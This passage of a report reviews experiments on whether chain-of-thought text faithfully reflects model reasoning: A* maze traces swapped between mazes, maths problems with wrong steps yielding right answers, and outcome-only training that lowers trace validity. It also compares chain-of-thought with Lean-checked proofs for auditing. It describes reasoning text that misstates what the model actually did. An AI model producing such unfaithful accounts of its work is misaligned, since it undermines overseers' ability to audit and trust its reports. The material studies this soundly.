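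The task was to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The algorithm was A*, which explores the most promising cell first. For each cell n it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A cell three steps from the start, with the goal two columns and three rows away, has g = 3, h = 5 and f = 8. A* keeps a list of cells to explore, takes the one with the lowest f, adds its neighbours to the list, and continues until it takes the goal. The record has one line for each cell that A* adds to the list and one for each cell it takes off.

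Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from each maze, a record of the A* search through it, and the correct path. For others, the researchers swapped the records so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with a record from an unrelated maze. A third group learned without records. The researchers counted a model's record as valid only if it led to the path the model gave and never broke the algorithm's rules, for example by entering a wall.

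| Training mazes | Records in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, unfamiliar caves | Valid records among correct paths, same kind of maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | No records |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

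The models that learned from correct records sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid record. This was rare on familiar mazes without loops but became common as problems got harder. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer records than any in the training data, 51.8% of the correct paths came with a valid record.

The swapped records gave the more surprising result. A model trained on them wrote out a search of some other maze, then gave the right path through the maze it had been given. It was right about as often as a model trained on correct records, and far more often on mazes with loops. Training with records greatly improved accuracy, which was 10.0% without them, but the records did not have to match the mazes. When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They suggest that the records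 help by being consistent rather than correct.

Further training rewarded the models only for correct paths, regardless of whether their records were valid. Developers often train reasoning models this way. On mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, accuracy also rose, but that share stayed about the same.

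The length of a record also did not show how difficult a problem was. The model trained on mazes without loops was tested on 100 grids with no walls, which were easy but unlike anything in its training. It solved only five, and often filled its entire available space before failing.

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that such text need not have a meaning, though it sometimes may, and that in safety-critical work it is better to have a third party verify the answers than to rely on the text. The experiment shows that text can raise accuracy without describing how the model got its answer, but not how often this happens in the large models people use. The models tested are tiny by current standards, and the researchers imposed the swapped records, whereas a large reasoning model develops its own text during training.

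### Wrong steps and right totals

A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that the content of the text matters more in other tasks. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems. In one, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees, and each manatee also has 18 of another organ. To find the organs per manatee, the model should add 21 glands and 18 others. If it adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, the step is wrong, but the arithmetic and the answer are still correct because both numbers are 21.

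The models learned only from valid solutions. On the longest problems of the kind they had trained on, 0.5% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. On problems about 50% longer, the share rose to 31.6%. In just over half of those cases, the mistake was like the one with the manatees, and a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed it.

Swapped solutions did not help here. A model trained on them answered 81.7% of familiar problems correctly, compared with 87.6% for a model trained to answer without showing any working. On harder problems, with 20 operations, a model trained on valid solutions scored 83.3% and one trained on swapped solutions scored 16.5%, which is close to the score for always answering zero. The maze result therefore does not hold for every task. Perhaps a network can find a path through a maze largely without the record, but can't do a long chain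 of sums without writing the intermediate results.

However, partly garbled text can help a model solve problems even when the text is no use to a reader. When the first 30% of the sentences in each training solution were a jumble of the original words and numbers, the model solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, though none of the solutions it wrote was valid as a whole. The model with no working solved 24.7%.

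### Chain-of-thought and certificates on the four questions

Set beside a proof that Lean has checked, chain-of-thought is weaker on validity and potentially stronger on selection.

| Audit question | Proof checked in Lean | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The kernel checks every step | Nothing checks the steps, and wrong ones can precede a right answer |
| Meaning | Someone must compare the formal statement with the intended one | The words are familiar, but "let me verify this" may not describe a real check |
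| Readability | Often poor, especially in long proofs | Each sentence is easy, but there can be thousands of them |
| Selection | Omits the search | May give reasons, which may be incomplete or false |

A checked proof is valid however the system found it, but nothing checks the steps in a pure language model's chain of thought. In the maze and manatee experiments, researchers could tell valid text from invalid only because they had a formal language for the steps and a program to check them. A developer who required every step of a model's reasoning to pass such a program would have built a hybrid system. Wang (2026) makes the same distinction in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, regarding a model's hidden states as the main site of its reasoning except in designs where the visible steps determine the answer, as they do with a symbolic solver.

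A reasoning model's text can reveal more than a hybrid system's plan about why one valid plan was selected over another. Suppose a reasoning model plans the delivery route from the start of this report. It sends the van to the clinic first, and its text includes the remark that rounds usually start in the north. The timetable is the same as before and the checker still accepts it, but the remark gives the auditor a lead on why the clinic came first, which the timetable does not provide.

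If the text cites only the shorter drive, the auditor learns less. Adding up the driving times for several routes takes some calculation, so the sums in the text probably contributed to the plan. But a preference for the north requires no calculation and, like the professor's opinion, could affect the choice without appearing in the text. The auditor would still need to try the day when the shorter route starts in the south, or delete the sentence about distance and see whether the plan changes. The text does make it easier to decide which tests to run.

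Many current hybrid systems are built on reasoning models, so they produce both a certificate and a chain-of-thought. The certificate establishes whether the result is valid, so a mistake in the chain-of-thought can't make a bad proof pass. The auditor can use the chain-of-thought for what the certificate doesn't cover. In the Tokyo Olympics proof described earlier, for example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text revealed a mistranslation that the automatic checks had missed, so the text helped with meaning as well as selection.

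Chain-of-thought can also contain a method that others can use. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models part of a stronger model's text on olympiad-style problems and let them continue. In 88% of the cases where both models succeeded, the weaker model first got the right answer before the text had stated it, so it wasn't simply copying the answer. A usable argument is valuable to a reader who has a certificate and wants to know why the result holds, even if the original model didn't depend on that argument.

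The text has to come from the run that produced the result, though, and be short enough for a person to read. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote 2.7 million messages, and a different model then wrote the Lean proof. An auditor would need a language model to search or summarise the messages, and no checker verifies the summary.
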